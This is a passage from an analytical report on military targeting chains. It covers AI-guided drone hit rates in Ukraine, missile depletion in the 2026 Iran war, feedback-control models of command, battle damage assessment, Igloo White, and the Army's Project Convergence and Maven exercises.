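| Elite pilot (Joshi) | 70–75% | 1.3–1.4 | 3 |
| Guided drone (Joshi) | 80% | 1.25 | 2 |

Jajcay's figure is the best evidence in the table because he kept a count, though it covers one team and drones without terminal guidance. His 43% excludes missions the team declined because of weather, faults or jamming. Including them lowers the rate to 20 to 30%.

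His figures also allow a rough estimate of what guidance could add. Enemy jamming brought down 31% of sorties. If guidance had saved all of those drones, and they had then hit as often as the rest, the rate would have risen from 43% to 62%. To reach 80%, guidance would also have had to prevent many of the crashes and misses. It could not have helped in the 10% of sorties in which the drone hit its target but the warhead failed to explode.

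Others doubted the 80% figure at the time. *Ukrainian AI drones claim 80% hit rate* (Euromaidan Press, 2025) quotes a Ukrainian drone commander who goes by "Michael", who had tested a lock-on system a couple of times and called the results "quite inconclusive". The system could lock on only when the target stood out clearly from its background. Azhnyuk says one brigade's hit rate rose from 20% to 80% with his modules, but he calls the results preliminary. Kate Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, suspects marketing drives much of the talk about AI in Ukrainian drones.

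The figures from 2026 are not much more reliable. A sergeant near Pokrovsk told DW that Helsing's older drone, the HF-1, had hit more than 50% of its targets after a poor start. Helsing gave no hit rate for the newer HX-2 and said that too few had flown at the front to judge it. On the day DW watched, the motor failed to start at first, and the crew later gave up because of cloud. The Hornet, an American-developed drone with a range of more than 200 km, had a success rate above 80% according to a Russian Telegram channel cited in Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*. A Russian channel has little reason to exaggerate a Ukrainian weapon's success, but it can't know how many Hornets Ukraine launched.

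A defence source told Janes (2026) that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets in three months, most of them with AI guidance. RSIS (2026), a research school in Singapore, reports that analysts counted 130 strikes by drones of this class on Russian supply vehicles in May. Dividing the strikes by the launches would not give a reliable hit rate, because the two figures cover different months and targets, and analysts can count only the strikes they find evidence of.

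Axe (2026), in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, argues that terminal guidance has largely solved the jamming problem that Jajcay described. That seems too strong for short-range drones. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%: Ukraine's National Guard rewired its drone war around cables*, reports that 70% of the drones the Guard uses now trail a fibre-optic cable, up from about a fifth. Cables snag and add weight, and in 2025 a drone with 10 km of cable cost about twice as much as a radio-controlled one. The Guard would have little reason to accept these drawbacks if cheap software had dealt with jamming. Axe's argument is stronger for drones like the Hornet, which can't trail 200 km of cable.

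Russia has begun painting bright stripes on its vehicles to confuse drones' software. Todd Humphreys, an engineer at the University of Texas, says in the Radionavigation Laboratory's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026) that the stripes can work, but only until developers retrain the software on thousands of images of striped vehicles.

### How the war with Iran used up missiles

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. In the first 96 hours they and their partners used about 5,197 munitions of 35 types, according to an estimate in FPRI's *Over 5,000 Munitions Shot in the First 96 Hours* (2026). Stocks stayed healthy for 21 types, including most bombs, but not for the other 14, which were mainly long-range missiles and the interceptors that shoot down incoming missiles. American and Gulf forces fired 943 Patriot interceptors in those four days, and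 the factory needs 18 months to replace them at 620 a year.

The pace of the first four days was higher than that of the whole war, because Iran's daily missile attacks then fell by about 90%, but the losses were still large. The table gives estimates for the main 39-day campaign, nearly all from CSIS. The replacement dates come from Park's *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory*. The other figures also draw on Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Munitions Used vs. Iran Will Take Years to Replace*, Small Wars Journal and Army Times' *US munitions depleted by Iran war will take years to restore*.

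| Missile | Purpose | Used by US forces | Stock back to its prewar level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomahawk | Long-range strike from ships | More than 1,000 of about 3,100 | Late 2030 |
| JASSM | Long-range strike from aircraft | More than 1,100 of about 4,400 | Within about a year |
| Patriot | Air and missile defence | 1,060–1,430 of 2,330 | Three years or more |
| THAAD | Defence against ballistic missiles | Up to 290 | End of 2029 |

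John reports that by November CSIS estimated that about two-thirds of Patriots had been used. CSIS judged that the United States still had enough for any plausible course of the war with Iran, and that the danger was a second war in the western Pacific. Fletcher (2026) explains in *US missile shortages create a range problem, report shows* that American forces may have to fall back on weapons with ranges under 300 miles. Ships and aircraft would then have to fire from within 300 miles of the target instead of 1,000, well within range of many enemy missiles.

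Damage to the sensing layer makes the shortage worse. Iran destroyed several radars that guided the defence, and FPRI points out that defenders with poorer tracking have to fire more interceptors at each missile. If one interceptor has an 80% chance of hitting, firing two raises the chance to 96% but uses up the stock twice as fast.

### More targets for the same missiles

Software that finds more targets may help a force that is short of missiles only if the force can tell which targets matter. Suppose the force has 100 missiles, and one target in ten is a launcher while the rest hardly matter. New software lengthens its target list from 200, including 20 launchers, to 1,000, including 100 launchers. If the force can pick out the launchers, it can now use all 100 missiles on them instead of 20. If it can't, and fires at random, it hits about ten launchers with either list. Once there is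 a worthwhile target for every missile, finding more adds nothing.

A commander with a long list of targets may also feel pressure to strike them all. American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the war. At that rate, using one Tomahawk per target would have exhausted the prewar stock in about three days. Recent production has been fewer than 200 missiles a year, or roughly one every two days. The campaign could continue because bombs were plentiful, but an aircraft has to get much closer to the target to drop one.

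When a force is short of munitions, the most useful software is software that rules targets out. If half the drones in a swarm are decoys, a defender who fires one interceptor at each drone wastes half the interceptors fired. A classifier that recognised the decoys would make the existing stock go as far as one twice its size, but any armed drone it mistook for a decoy would get through.

### Whether cheap drones remove the limit

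Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, expects the shortage of precise weapons to ease. In the same interview as Joshi, he said that war had entered an era of "precise mass", in which cheaper manufacturing, AI and the spread of precision guidance let almost anyone make accurate weapons in large numbers. He imagined one person overseeing perhaps 50 drones that steer themselves over the last two kilometres.

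*Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (Thomas, 2026) reports that Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, puts drones' share of battlefield strikes at 95%. RSIS says that drones of the Hornet's class cost thousands of dollars each. At $5,000 each, the 10,000 Hornets that Ukraine used in three months would cost $50 million, about the price of 13 Patriot interceptors at $3.9 million each.

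Cheap drones can't do everything expensive missiles do. Jajcay's FPVs carried at most 1.5 kg of explosive, against roughly 450 kg in a Tomahawk, and 300 small explosions on the roof of a bunker don't do the same damage as one large explosion inside it. The Hornet flies about an eighth as far as a Tomahawk. Interceptor drones can catch slow attack drones, but not ballistic missiles. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with Ukrainian soldiers and manufacturers, concludes that a force needs a mixture, because armies can't get high-end missiles in large numbers and cheap drones carry too little. Experts consulted for *There's no shortcut to replenish US munitions stockpiles* (Novelly and Williams, 2026) don't expect low-cost weapons to fix the American shortage soon.

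Jajcay doubts that FPV drones are a bargain even at short range. One sortie cost about $500, while a mortar shell cost less than $100, and he couldn't recall a target beyond mortar range. Terminal guidance only weakens this objection, since even a drone that always hit would cost five times as much as a shell.

The case for precise mass looks convincing against trucks, guns and radars within about 200 km of the front. Mobile launchers in that zone are also good targets, because they are soft and a force can afford to keep cheap drones flying near the roads they use. The argument is weak for missile defence and for a war across the Pacific, where the American shortage matters most.

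### Why hardware improves more slowly

Engineers retrained Maven's software overnight in 2022 and could copy the improved version to every user at almost no cost, but a factory has to build each missile separately. Park gives the example of the JASSMs in the 2027 budget, which should be under contract six months into the fiscal year. The first missile arrives 36 months after that and the last one 11 months later, 53 months after the fiscal year begins.

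Extra money can't shorten production times much when every factory depends on the same few suppliers. FPRI reports that one company makes the engines for most American cruise missiles, one plant in Utah makes the oxidiser for all solid rocket motors, and one plant in Tennessee, built during the Second World War, makes the high explosives. Welders and technicians are scarce too. In August the Pentagon announced agreements to triple production of Patriot interceptors and quadruple that of THAAD interceptors (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon moves to triple Patriot, quadruple THAAD interceptor production*), but these are capacity targets that the factories have yet to reach. A GAO audit published in November found that the Pentagon had no overall plan linking munitions production to its needs.

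Drone makers work faster but also have bottlenecks. Both Ukraine and Russia depend on Chinese motors, magnets and batteries. Kostiuk and colleagues add that the Ukrainian government can afford only about a third of what its industry could produce, so Ukraine's output is limited by money. Batteries improve slowly. If the energy they store per kilogram grew by 5% a year, it would take about 14 years to double.

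Repair and training take time as well. About a quarter of the drones that reached Jajcay's team had a fault that stopped them from taking off. A software update fixed some, and the team stripped many of the others for parts. The basic course for Ukrainian drone pilots lasted five weeks, and becoming really good could take months. Joshi's 30 minutes of training covers only one part of the job, hitting a target with a guided drone. The HX-2 crew that DW visited also had a navigator, and a technician and an electrician who got the motor started.

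Some hardware can be upgraded or restocked in about a year. Russia moved from eight-element to twelve-element antennas in about 13 months, because an antenna is a small part that fits onto an existing bomb. American forces fired more than 1,100 JASSMs, but stocks will recover within about a year because the Air Force had been ordering nearly 500 a year for a decade. By comparison, the military had ordered an average of only 86 Tomahawks a year.

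## Why the loop must close: delay, feedback and overload

An attack fails if any step takes too long, and the next attack will be no better aimed unless somebody finds out what this one did. Since the 1970s, some control engineers have applied the methods they use for thermostats and autopilots to military command.

### Command as feedback control

Joel Lawson of the US Naval Electronic Systems Command drew the best-known of these models in the 1970s and developed it in a 1981 paper. As Orr explains in *Combat Operations C3I* (1983), it has five functions: sense, process, compare, decide and act. Sensing covers all data gathering. Processing extracts meaning from the signals, with help from outside information such as intelligence reports. The force then compares the resulting picture with a desired state set by somebody outside the loop, decides how to move the actual state towards it, and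 acts.

Boyd's loop has no separate step for comparing the situation with the desired state. A hunt for missile launchers needs an aim, such as preventing any launches that night, just as a thermostat needs a set temperature. A staff with the wrong aim will correct the wrong thing, however good its sensors are.

Kennedy (2021), in *OODA Loop 2.0*, applies Lawson's timeline to a cruise missile attack at sea. The defenders have to detect the missile, raise the alarm, decide and fire early enough for their own missile to meet it. If the attacking missile flies at 300 metres a second and first appears on radar 30 km away, all of that has to fit into 100 seconds. Lawson later added the enemy's loop to his diagram. Both sides sense and act on the same environment, and each tries to move it towards a different desired state.

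In *Command-and-Control (C2) Theory* (1986), Michael Athans, a control engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, lists eight functions for a defensive battle, from detecting threats and sorting them from decoys, through planning and assigning weapons, to damage assessment. He writes that a centralised headquarters makes good use of scarce weapons, but sending every question to it may take too long, and the enemy can knock it out. Units that act entirely alone are quick and hard to disable, but they waste weapons, for example when two ships fire at the same missile. Athans wants something in between, but admits that there are no general guidelines on how to start designing it.

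A year later he was more cautious. Levis and Athans (1987), in *The Quest for a C3 Theory*, note that engineers had been modifying Lawson's diagram since he drew it. A newer version had six stages, and people could reasonably disagree about where planning belonged. Real forces also run many loops at once, and a diagram that shows them all soon becomes unmanageable. They quote the analyst Tom Rona's axiom that the enemy is the most important element in the design. Unlike a room regulated by a thermostat, an enemy tries to deceive the system.

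Levis and Athans kept a simple definition of uncertainty as the gap between what a commander needs to know and what the commander does know. More sensors may narrow the gap by adding to what the commander knows, but more data doesn't necessarily do so, since somebody still has to make sense of it. A standing rule that any pilot who identifies a launcher may attack it also narrows the gap, because the commander no longer needs to know where each launcher is.

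None of these drawings shows how long each step takes, and neither does Boyd's. In 2005 the Swedish psychologist Berndt Brehmer combined Boyd's loop with the feedback models in a "dynamic OODA loop" that restored the delays. In Kennedy's plainer terms, sensor delay is the time from an event to its detection, and processing delay is the time from detection until somebody has the information in usable form. Implementation time runs from the decision to the start of the action, and action time runs from there until the action takes effect. Brehmer used control engineers' terms for the last two, "dead time" and "time constant". The distinction is useful because different people and equipment cause each delay.

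### Sixty minutes, forty, twenty-six

Suppose a force hunts launchers that park between moves, and each attack takes an hour. Taking the image and sending it down takes 10 minutes, analysis 20, the decision 15, tasking an aircraft 5 and the flight 10. The force then buys software that does the analysis in 20 seconds, and later cuts the decision to one minute.

| Step | Before | Faster analysis | Faster analysis and decision |
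|---|---|---|---|
| Image and downlink | 10 min | 10 min | 10 min |
| Analysis | 20 min | 20 s | 20 s |
| Decision | 15 min | 15 min | 1 min |
| Tasking | 5 min | 5 min | 5 min |
| Flight | 10 min | 10 min | 10 min |
| Total | 60 min | about 40 min | about 26 min |
| Chance that the launcher is still there | 14% | 26% | 42% |

The last row assumes that launchers stay parked for 30 minutes on average and are equally likely to leave in any minute, however long they have been there. Their stays then follow an exponential distribution, so the chance that a launcher is still there after t minutes is e^(−t/30).

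Making the analysis 60 times as fast shortened the loop by only a third, and making it instantaneous would increase that reduction by less than half a percentage point. After the second change, the camera and the aircraft account for 20 of the 26 minutes, so the next gain has to come from moving one of them closer.

If every launcher instead stays for exactly 30 minutes, the faster analysis doesn't help by itself. A camera that spots a launcher at a random moment in its stay leaves between 0 and 30 minutes to hit it. An attack that takes 60 or even 40 minutes always arrives too late, while one that takes 26 minutes has a 12% chance of arriving in time. A force that bought only the analysis software would destroy no more launchers than before and might wrongly conclude that the software didn't work.

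Arriving in time is only one condition for success. If the sensors detect 90% of launchers, the links deliver 90% of the messages and the weapon hits 70% of the time, all three steps succeed 57% of the time. Multiplying that by the chance that the launcher is still there gives an overall success rate of 8% for the original loop, 15% with faster analysis and 24% with a faster decision as well. If the force instead made its sensors, links and weapons perfect but kept the hour-long loop, it would destroy 14% of the launchers, compared with 24% for ordinary equipment and a 26-minute loop.

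The steps may not fail independently, because a storm can blind the camera and ground the aircraft at the same time. Even then, the whole attack cannot succeed more often than its least reliable step.

### What a second look is worth

Weapons miss, so a force also needs to know when to fire again. Suppose it has 80 missiles, each with a 70% chance of destroying its target, and faces more targets than the missiles can destroy. If crews fire two missiles at each target without checking the result of the first, they attack 40 targets. Both missiles miss 9% of the time, so the crews destroy about 36 targets.

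If they fire one missile, look, and fire a second only after a miss, each target takes 1.3 missiles on average. The 80 missiles then cover about 62 targets and destroy about 56 of them. The entire gain of 20 comes from not firing at targets already destroyed, which took about 28 of the 40 second missiles in the first case.

Observers don't have to be perfect. If they judge one result in five wrongly, calling some hits misses and some misses hits, the force still destroys about 50 targets. But the staff will believe that some surviving targets were destroyed, and those may do damage later.

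Looking also takes time. If there are only 40 launchers, with the same 30-minute average stay, and the look takes half an hour, most of the launchers that the first missile missed will have driven off. Firing two missiles at once destroys about 36 launchers and uses 80 missiles, while looking first destroys about 31 and uses about 44. A force should therefore look first if it is short of missiles, and fire two at once if it faces a few launchers that it must not miss.

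### Battle damage assessment in practice

According to Just Security's *What Counts as a Win?*, analysts assess an attack by asking what physical damage it did, whether the target can still do its job, and how the loss affects the enemy's wider system. In the launcher case, they would ask whether the truck burned, whether it can still fire, and whether the enemy can keep launching missiles at the same rate without it. They combine overhead images, intercepted signals, pilots' reports and human sources. A drone may show the explosion live, but confirming that the weapon hit the right building, or who was inside, often takes weeks.

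Early reports of bomb damage have repeatedly claimed too much. In 1991, US Central Command used pilots' reports to estimate that bombing had eliminated nearly half of the armour in Iraq's elite Republican Guard divisions. CIA analysts found far less damage in satellite images, and many of the tanks still worked when the ground war began. In 1999, NATO pilots believed they had destroyed more than 120 Serbian tanks. A team that later searched the ground confirmed that 93 tanks had been hit and only 26 completely destroyed. The pilots had gun-camera film of the hits, but a burning decoy can look like a tank from several kilometres up.

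Even though the loop has closed, such figures are wrong, and a commander who acts on them stops too soon or moves on to the wrong targets.

The war with Iran in 2026 produced a more complicated version of the same problem, because American and Israeli officials were counting different things. By early April, US forces had struck more than 12,300 targets. Britzky, Bertrand and colleagues, in *US intelligence assesses Iran maintains significant missile launching capability, sources say*, report that American intelligence judged roughly half of Iran's launchers intact, while Israeli officials said 20 to 25% were still operational. The Israelis left out launchers that bombing had buried in caves and tunnels, which the American figure may have included. The lower figure is better for planning the next day's defence because buried launchers can't fire immediately, but Iran had bulldozers to dig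 them out, so the higher figure is better for planning the next few months.

Later assessments supported the higher figure. In May, the agencies reported that Iran still had about 70% of its mobile launchers and had regained access to 30 of its 33 missile sites along the Strait of Hormuz, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. intelligence shows Iran retains substantial missile capabilities* (2026). American planners were short of bunker-busting bombs and had often tried to seal the sites' entrances instead of destroying what was inside. i24NEWS's *Iran retains significant missile capability despite weeks of US-led strikes* adds that Iran used decoys and quickly restored damaged launchers.

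The Pentagon called the April report "completely wrong" and publicly cited a different measure, the 90% fall in Iran's missile attacks. That is a good measure of the danger to people in the region that week, but a poor measure of what Iran had left, because launches can fall when bombs have destroyed launchers, when rubble temporarily blocks the tunnels, or when Iran is saving missiles.

The uncertainty stayed large even with satellites and months to look. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran still has thousands of missiles despite war, US intelligence says* puts the American estimate in November at 1,500 to 2,500 missiles. Jim Lamson, a former CIA analyst of Iran's military, said that confidence in such counts can be "extremely low" even with all the classified information.

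### Igloo White and the trucks

An American campaign in Laos shows how a force can run a fast loop for years without finding out how well it works. By 1966 Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, had lost faith in bombing North Vietnam. The Jasons, a group of university scientists, proposed instead to scatter sensors and mines along the Ho Chi Minh trail, the network of jungle roads that carried North Vietnamese troops and supplies south through Laos. McNamara went ahead over the objections of his senior commanders. The part that survived was called Igloo White.

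According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Igloo White* (2004), aircraft dropped the system's sensors in strings of five or six so that at least three in each string would survive. Some hung in the trees and picked up sound, while others stuck in the ground and detected vibrations. The batteries lasted a few weeks, after which aircraft had to drop more sensors. According to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Igloo White*, crews planted more than 20,000 sensors in Laos, with antennas that looked like small trees or bushes.

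The sensors' signals were too weak to travel far, so aircraft circled day and night to relay them to a base at Nakhon Phanom in Thailand. Two IBM computers, the most powerful then available, stored maps of the trail and the position of every sensor. Analysts worked out the direction and speed of each convoy and where it would be next, and a strike aircraft might arrive within five minutes. All four layers were in place by the end of 1967, and the first three were quick even by present standards.

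The sensors gave the usual false alarms, set off by wind, thunder and animals, especially frogs. The North Vietnamese drove animals along the trail and hung buckets of urine in the trees to fool the devices that detected people by smell. But the worst problem was assessing damage at the other end of the loop, because strikes often came at night or through thick forest, and nobody could walk down the road the next morning to count wrecks.

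The Air Force published a count for each dry season, when most of the traffic moved. According to the staff of a Senate subcommittee, most officials, including Air Force officers, discounted this count by about 30%. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency cut the pilots' claims by 75%, using a formula that the magazine calls arbitrary.

| Dry season | Trucks claimed destroyed or damaged | Less 30% | Less 75% |
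|---|---|---|---|
| 1968–69 | 6,000 | 4,200 | 1,500 |
| 1969–70 | 10,000 | 7,000 | 2,500 |
| 1970–71 | 20,000 | 14,000 | 5,000 |

The Senate staff pointed out that the last claim was larger than the number of trucks the US embassy believed to be in all of North Vietnam. The Air Force historian Eduard Mark later partly defended the claims, finding that they roughly matched the number of trucks North Vietnam imported from its allies. Mark accepts that this doesn't prove the claims right, but it makes a wild exaggeration less likely. The embassy's figure was an estimate too, and the CIA's reports were not always accurate.

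The discounts didn't solve the problem, because taking off a fixed percentage leaves the trend unchanged, and all three columns still more than triple in two years. The numbers would rise whether the bombing was improving or crews were claiming more generously each year. The published figures also don't separate the trucks that sensors found from those that gunship crews found for themselves, so they can't show what the sensors added.

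Truck counts were also a doubtful measure of progress towards the desired state, in Lawson's terms, which was that troops and supplies stopped reaching South Vietnam. Even at the height of the bombing, the North Vietnamese built one or two miles of new road a day, and Igloo White had no sensors on some of the routes. In 1972, North Vietnamese tanks reached South Vietnam after driving the length of the trail undetected.

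### When faster correction makes things worse

A loop can also go wrong when every report is accurate, if the reports arrive late. An artillery crew offers a simple case. The shells land 100 metres to the right of the target, an observer reports the miss, and the crew shifts its aim to the left. The rule is:

x(k+1) = x(k) − g·x(k−d)

Here x(k) is how far to the right of the target round k lands, and g is the share of the reported miss that the crew corrects. The delay d is how many rounds out of date the report is. With no delay, each miss is (1 − g) times the one before, so the misses shrink whenever g is between 0 and 2. Even a crew that overcorrects by 20% soon hits the target. With a delay of one round, the misses shrink only if g is below 1.

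| Correction | Delay | Start | Round 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| g = 1.2 | None | 100 m | −20 | 4 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| g = 0.5 | One round | 100 m | 50 | 0 | −25 | −25 | −13 | 0 |
| g = 1 | One round | 100 m | 0 | −100 | −100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| g = 1.2 | One round | 100 m | −20 | −140 | −116 | 52 | 191 | 129 |

In the third row, the crew corrects by exactly the reported miss. The first correction puts the next round on target, but the crew then receives another report of a 100-metre miss, from before the correction, and shifts its aim by another 100 metres. The shells swing from side to side for as long as the crew keeps firing, and in the last row the swings grow.

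Deciding more often can cause this, because the force then makes more decisions before it learns the result of the first. Suppose a staff moves aircraft between two sectors using reports that are an hour old. It decides once an hour, each time moving enough aircraft to remove half of the reported imbalance. With a delay of one step, the limit on g is 1, so a g of 0.5 is safe. New software then lets the staff decide every ten minutes, but the reports are still an hour old. The delay is now six steps, which lowers the limit to about 0.24. Trying to remove half of the reported imbalance each time now sends the aircraft back and forth in growing swings, although every layer works at least as well as before.

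The staff could avoid this by moving about a twelfth of the imbalance each time, by waiting for fresh reports, or by accounting for the aircraft already on their way. The last method is a projection, since it replaces an old report with a forecast of the present. According to Orr, Lawson wanted projections used only in the decision step, because he feared they would make the system unstable. Orr thought this rule impractical, because where forces are about to be may matter more to a commander than where they are now.

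Both men had a point. The artillery crew in the third row would do better to project, because it knows exactly what correction it has ordered. But if the order never reached the gun and the crew assumed it had, the crew would keep missing by 100 metres until the next report. Projection works well for a force's own recent actions and less well for an enemy's. The equation also leaves out the other side's reactions, so it doesn't describe how two automated forces could escalate by responding to each other.

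### How a headquarters collapses

People slow down or make mistakes when too many decisions arrive at once, and their mistakes create more work. Hubbard, Kott and Martin (2016), in *Inducing and Mitigating a Self-Reinforcing Degradation in Decision-making Teams*, turn this into a small model. A headquarters receives orders from above and requests for decisions from the field, and sends out commands. Some of the commands are wrong. Each wrong one causes trouble, and the field sends back new requests. In symbols:

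x₁(k+1) = u + x₂(k)

x₂(k+1) = K·f(x₁(k))·x₁(k)

f(x) = 1 − 1/(1 + e^((x−a)/b))

Here u is the inflow from above, x₁ is the number of commands sent out, and x₂ is the number of requests from the field. The share of wrong commands, f, follows an S-curve that stays near zero while the load is light, climbs steeply as the load nears a, and levels off near 1. At a load of a, half the commands are wrong, and b sets how gradual the climb is. K is how many new requests each wrong command produces. A confused unit or an enemy who exploits mistakes makes K larger.

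The headquarters' load, x₁, can stay steady only where the inflow u equals x₁(1 − K·f(x₁)). With K = 1.5, a = 100 and b = 10, no such load exists for an inflow above about 66.5. The table shows two headquarters that start with no requests from the field. One round is the time it takes for commands to go out and the resulting requests to come back.

| Round | Load at an inflow of 60 | Load at an inflow of 70 | Share of commands wrong at 70 |
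|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 70 | 5% |
| 2 | 62 | 75 | 8% |
| 3 | 62 | 79 | 10% |
| 4 | 62 | 82 | 15% |
| 5 | 62 | 88 | 23% |
| 6 | 62 | 101 | 51% |
| 7 | 62 | 147 | 99% |
| 8 | 62 | 289 | 100% |

The first headquarters settles near 62, with about 2% of its commands wrong. The second gets one-sixth more work from above. It looks busy but competent for the first four rounds and is useless by the seventh. Even at the highest inflow a headquarters can bear, only 8% of its commands are wrong, so there is little warning of failure.

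A brief surge can have the same effect as a permanent one. If a surge lifts the first headquarters' load above about 86, the load keeps rising even after the inflow returns to 60. An enemy therefore wouldn't have to keep up the pressure, because a burst of decoys and false reports on a busy day might be enough.

Hubbard and colleagues then connect several such units into a hierarchy. An overloaded unit sends more questions to its superior, which becomes overloaded too. The superior then passes worse orders to its other subordinates, so the trouble spreads to units that were coping. In the simulations, the network's error rate stayed nearly constant as the work increased, and then the network collapsed quickly. Adding a broker, which steers work away from units that send back many questions, let the network handle more work before it collapsed.

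Their other remedies include dropping the least important work, giving lower units more authority, and command by negation, in which subordinates act unless a superior objects. Each cuts either the inflow or the number of questions that come back. In the example, though, the limit depends much more on capacity than on confusion. Doubling K to 3 lowers the highest bearable inflow from 66.5 to about 60, while raising a from 100 to 150 lifts it to about 111.

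Software that helps a staff get through more decisions may not prevent overload, because it often produces more decisions to make. The tools in the DASH 2 experiment produced about 300 options for each problem. If new software raises a to 150 but also doubles the inflow from 60 to 120, a headquarters that was comfortably within its old limit will exceed its new one.

The figures in the example are invented, and no data from real headquarters support the model. Hubbard and colleagues present it as a guide to what to look for, not as a prediction. Psychologists have shown the S-curve many times in simple laboratory tasks, but have little conclusive evidence for it in team decisions. Real staffs can also ignore messages, which prevents a runaway but causes other problems. The general warning still seems sound, because it assumes only that hurried people make more mistakes and that mistakes create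 more work.

### Whether the loop really must close

Some attacks do not need a closed loop. A bunker or a bridge does not move, so staff can measure its position months ahead, and a cruise missile can follow a stored route to it without anyone observing the target that day. A force with enough missiles can also send three without checking the target between them. If each has a 70% chance of hitting, at least one will hit 97% of the time.

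The strike can thus be an open loop, but the decision about what to do next needs feedback. In June 2025, American B-2 bombers dropped several 30,000-pound bombs on a fixed target, Iran's buried uranium enrichment plant at Fordo. President Trump said within hours that the strikes, which also hit two other sites, had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear programme. Fortune (2025) reports that a preliminary Defense Intelligence Agency assessment found that the entrance had collapsed but the underground structure had survived. The assessment also suggested that Iran had moved at least some of its highly enriched uranium out of its nuclear sites beforehand.

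Just Security notes that the agency had low confidence in this assessment, and the CIA's director soon said that other intelligence showed severe damage. The bombers had needed little feedback to carry out their plan, but anyone deciding whether to send them again needed to know which account was right.

Area fire is another exception, because it uses ammunition in place of information. If a truck is somewhere in a square kilometre of forest and each bomb destroys everything within a hundredth of that area, one bomb dropped at random has a 1% chance of destroying the truck, and 69 bombs have an even chance. Igloo White worked partly this way. Its sensors could not locate a truck exactly, so aircraft covered the zone with "area-type ordnance", as Brigadier General William Evans explained in 1971. This was possible over thinly populated jungle for a country with a great many bombs, but in a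 town it would kill far more bystanders than enemies.

People can also keep the loop closed by doing the work of a missing machine. Where the trail lay beyond the reach of the relay equipment, aircrews interpreted the sensor signals by hand and radioed in the results. Elsewhere, they kept their own tracks of the convoys in case the link failed or a computer crashed. People also stood in for the missing damage assessment. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the CIA used information from its agents in the enemy's ranks to dispute the Air Force's truck counts, and the two never agreed on a number.

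## Automated targeting chains in exercises and in war

Half a century after Igloo White, the US Army set up a faster targeting chain at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona. It produced the field's best-known speed figure, a reduction from 20 minutes to 20 seconds.

### Twenty seconds at Yuma

Project Convergence 2020 was the first in a yearly series of Army demonstrations. According to C4ISRNet's *The Army just conducted a massive test of its battlefield artificial intelligence* (2020), the Army set its simulated battles in 2035 and fought them with a chain of AI programs, networks and autonomous systems.

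C4ISRNet's *US Army uses satellites to affect the state of the battlefield* (2020) describes one version of the chain. A satellite took images and sent them to a ground station, where an AI program called Prometheus detected threats and turned them into targeting data. The station passed the data by satellite link to Yuma, where it appeared in the soldiers' map software. A second AI program, FIRESTORM, recommended a weapon for each threat. A person then approved the recommendation, which was the only human decision between the image and the order.

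Officials timed different intervals. The 20 seconds that C4ISRNet reported ran from the collection of sensor data to the order to engage, and depended on the quality of the network and the number of relays. General Mike Murray, who ran Army Futures Command, gave "less than 20 seconds" for the interval from the detection of a target to the artillery opening fire, which starts and ends later, according to Breaking Defense's *Target Gone In 20 Seconds*. Neither interval includes the wait for a satellite to come overhead, the flight of the shell or a check on what it hit.

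Those omissions matter a lot for the standard launcher, which is in the open for 36 minutes. Suppose a satellite passes every six hours, a shell takes a minute to arrive, and every shell hits. With the old 20-minute chain, the satellite has to pass in the first 15 minutes of the launcher's stop, so the chance of destroying the launcher is about 4%. With the 20-second chain, the satellite can pass at almost any time in the 36 minutes, and the chance is just under 10%. Making the chain 60 times as fast would therefore a little more than double the number of launchers destroyed, and the Army would need more satellites to do much better.

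The twenty-second figure also applies only to runs in which the chain worked. Roque watched the demonstration of 23 September with the Army's leaders and reported "multiple misfires along the way" in *Lessons learned*. The event combined 34 technologies. If each had worked 98% of the time, independently of the others, all 34 would have worked together only about half the time.

The U.S. Army's own account, *Army to build on results from first Project Convergence exercise*, is vaguer about human approval. It describes FIRESTORM as recommending the best weapons crews and giving them their tasks, but does not mention the person who gave approval.

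### Twenty people instead of two thousand

The 18th Airborne Corps, an Army headquarters for rapid deployment, tested a similar chain for longer. Its commander in 2020, General Michael Kurilla, told it to become the Army's first AI-enabled corps, and it began a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. General John Cogbill, quoted by MeriTalk, said the early ones purely tested fires, meaning artillery and other strikes. Software searched data covering a wide area for potential targets, and the corps sent them digitally to a weapons crew.

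*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a CSET study of this work, found that the corps matched the targeting cell of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which many regard as the most efficient in American history. That cell had more than 2,000 staff, according to Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*, while the corps needed about 20. The corps did this in exercises, according to Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance.

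Some of the hundredfold saving in staff is surely real, because much of the old work consisted of collecting data, matching munitions and asking for permission by hand, and software handles such routine work well. But the comparison is between an exercise and a war. In 2003 the staff had to deal with real Iraqi deception, bad reports and the consequences of mistakes. The headcount of the targeting cell also leaves out the engineers who build and maintain the software. And a small cell can get through as much work as a large one while making more errors, so output per person does not measure how many targets were the right ones.

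According to the same study, the corps wanted Maven and its soldiers to help a commander process 1,000 tactical decisions an hour. This was a goal, though people often repeat it as a result. At that rate, one commander would make a decision every 3.6 seconds. If 20 people divided the decisions equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision, which is enough to glance at an image and a map but hardly enough to find out when anyone last checked the record behind them.

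Since those two results, exercises such as the Air Force's DASH series have mostly timed single planning tasks. The most important evidence on whole targeting chains from 2025 and 2026 comes from systems in use.

### The Maven Smart System

The Pentagon started Project Maven because drones and satellites were collecting far more images than analysts could look at. The project's first software only marked objects in those images. Palantir then built this into the Maven Smart System, which covers most of the kill chain on one screen.

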